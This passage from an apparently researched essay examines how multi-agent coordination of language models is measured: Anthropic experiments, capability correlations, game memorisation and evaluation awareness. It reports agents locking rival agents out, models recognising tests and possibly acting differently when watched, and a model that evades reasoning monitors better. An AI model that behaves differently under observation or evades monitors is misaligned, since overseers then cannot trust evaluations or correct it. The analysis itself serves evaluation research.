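In the first, a search for security flaws, a team of 45 Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws and independent agents found 21. The two groups searched different areas, so the counts don't measure the effect of coordination. The methods seem to complement each other, since only 12 flaws were on both lists and the team missed nine that the independent agents found. The team's agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. But no agent's work depended on another's, so the experiment provides little evidence about jobs where one agent's mistake holds up the rest.

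The second experiment did involve this kind of dependence. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Anthropic tracked the share of proposed changes that reached the main program and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents.

| Models | Changes merged | Code shared |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | few | agents worked on the same files |
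| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | most | very little |
| Sonnet 5 | most | a relatively large amount |

In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and the Opus 4.6 agents 980, but they abandoned many that conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview solved this problem as measured by merged changes alone, mostly by not sharing files. That may be a sensible way to divide some projects, but it is weak evidence that the agents could handle work that is harder to divide.

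Neither measure covers the quality of the result. Every group produced a bad game, with a baffling interface and a speed that didn't suit human players. Giving the agents fixed roles or a chief executive made little difference. The agents' poor judgement about games may have mattered more here than their coordination.

In the third experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible goals for the same piece of software, and ran the experiment 120 times per model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement. The final outcome can obscure earlier conflict, because in some of the Mythos 5 runs that ended in a truce, one agent had first locked the others out.

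These experiments are more like work than a card game is, but they tested only one developer's models, mostly working with copies of themselves, on tasks that Anthropic chose.

### Does general ability predict coordination?

If more capable models always coordinated better, a general benchmark could replace many of these games. In several studies, more capable models did coordinate better. In *The Collaboration Tax*, the weakest of the eleven models lost about half of their solo success when they had to collaborate, and stronger ones lost less. When Riedl repeated the guessing game with other models, three capable ones did about as well as GPT-4.1, while the small Llama 3.1 8B largely failed. Anthropic's hidden-profile groups also did better when their models had greater general ability.

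Part of the pattern in *The Collaboration Tax* could be arithmetic, because independent chances of success multiply. Even with perfect coordination, two models that each succeed 50 per cent of the time alone would both succeed only 25 per cent of the time, a drop of half. For two models that each succeed 90 per cent of the time, the rate would fall to 81 per cent, a drop of a tenth.

Other results show little or no relationship. Among the models that shared information at no cost, Yadav and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 between general capability and team output. With eight models, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so this is very weak evidence either way. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 four times out of five would take about 29 independent models. Sinishaw and colleagues found that larger models did not reliably do better. Tessera and colleagues report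 that two mid-sized models in ALEM scored higher for coordination than for base tasks.

The 41-model study has more data and finds that model size has a small effect. A model ten times larger played about 5 to 6 per cent closer to the best joint outcome, on a scale where 0 is that outcome and 1 is the selfish equilibrium. Scores on a mathematics test had no clear effect. The choice of game mattered far more, with 64 per cent of play coming close to the best joint outcome in the weakest-link game and 0.5 per cent in the common-pool game.

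*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that stronger models can worsen the collective result when resources are limited. Anthropic also notes that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly, and that its Mythos models often locked other agents out before making peace.

These findings are consistent if ability matters most when the hard part is working out what to do. A model that can't follow the state of a maze or combine two maps will coordinate badly even if it tries to cooperate. Once a model can do those things, its general ability is a much weaker predictor of whether it will share information, leave enough for others or seek a truce.

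### Games the models already know

Training data probably includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma and other classic games, so language models may repeat a known answer instead of working one out. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models do reason in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In its tournaments, models from different developers played in distinct styles, and their explanations mentioned the opponent and how long the game might last. Random opponents and an uncertain end also created far more situations than a model could have memorised.

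That is good evidence against copying exact sequences of moves, but weaker evidence against relying on familiar advice, such as cooperating first and retaliating after a defection, because that advice would also produce sensible play in new situations.

Changing the story and the payoffs separately gives a sharper test. In the usual stag hunt, a share of the stag is worth 2 and a hare is worth 1. If a designer keeps the story but makes the hare worth 3, hunting hare is always better, so an agent that still hunts stag is following the story. If the designer keeps the original payoffs but turns the hunters into two firms choosing a technical standard, an agent that understands the problem should play much as before. An agent that passes both tests is at least taking the payoffs into account.

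### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Fortune (2025) reported in October that in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated assessment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had voiced suspicions that it was being tested. Anthropic took this as a sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic.

Newer figures are hard to compare. According to Forkast, the safety lab Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that the model might be less aware of tests or might just mention them less often. The count can also rise for reasons unrelated to awareness. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30 per cent more such comments than Opus 4.6, but *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, attributes this mainly to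 the model refusing more often and phrasing its refusals differently.

Current models still have this problem. According to the highlights in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, is better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had already warned that a model with no observed failures is not necessarily reliable across settings.

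All these figures come from tests of alignment, so they don't show how often agents recognise a coordination test. To see how much recognition could matter, suppose agents share information in 80 per cent of runs overall and always share when they recognise a test. If they recognise a fraction *r* of the runs as tests, their sharing rate in the rest is (0.80 − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

| Runs recognised as a test | Sharing rate in the other runs |
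|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 16% | 76% |
| 43% | 65% |
| 70% | 33% |

Agents with the same score of 80 per cent could therefore behave very differently from one another at work. Counting the runs in which agents mention a test gives only a rough lower limit on *r*.

When agents are told they are playing a game, their score can show that they are able to coordinate, since knowing about the test does not give them a skill they lack. But the score is poor evidence of what they do when they think the consequences are real. To check this, a researcher can set the same problem twice, once as a game and once inside an ordinary work task, and compare how often agents share what they know. A large difference would show that the game score is a poor guide to how agents behave at work. A small difference would be some evidence that it is a good guide, but agents may recognise both versions as tests, so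 the researcher would also need records of how they behave in actual use.
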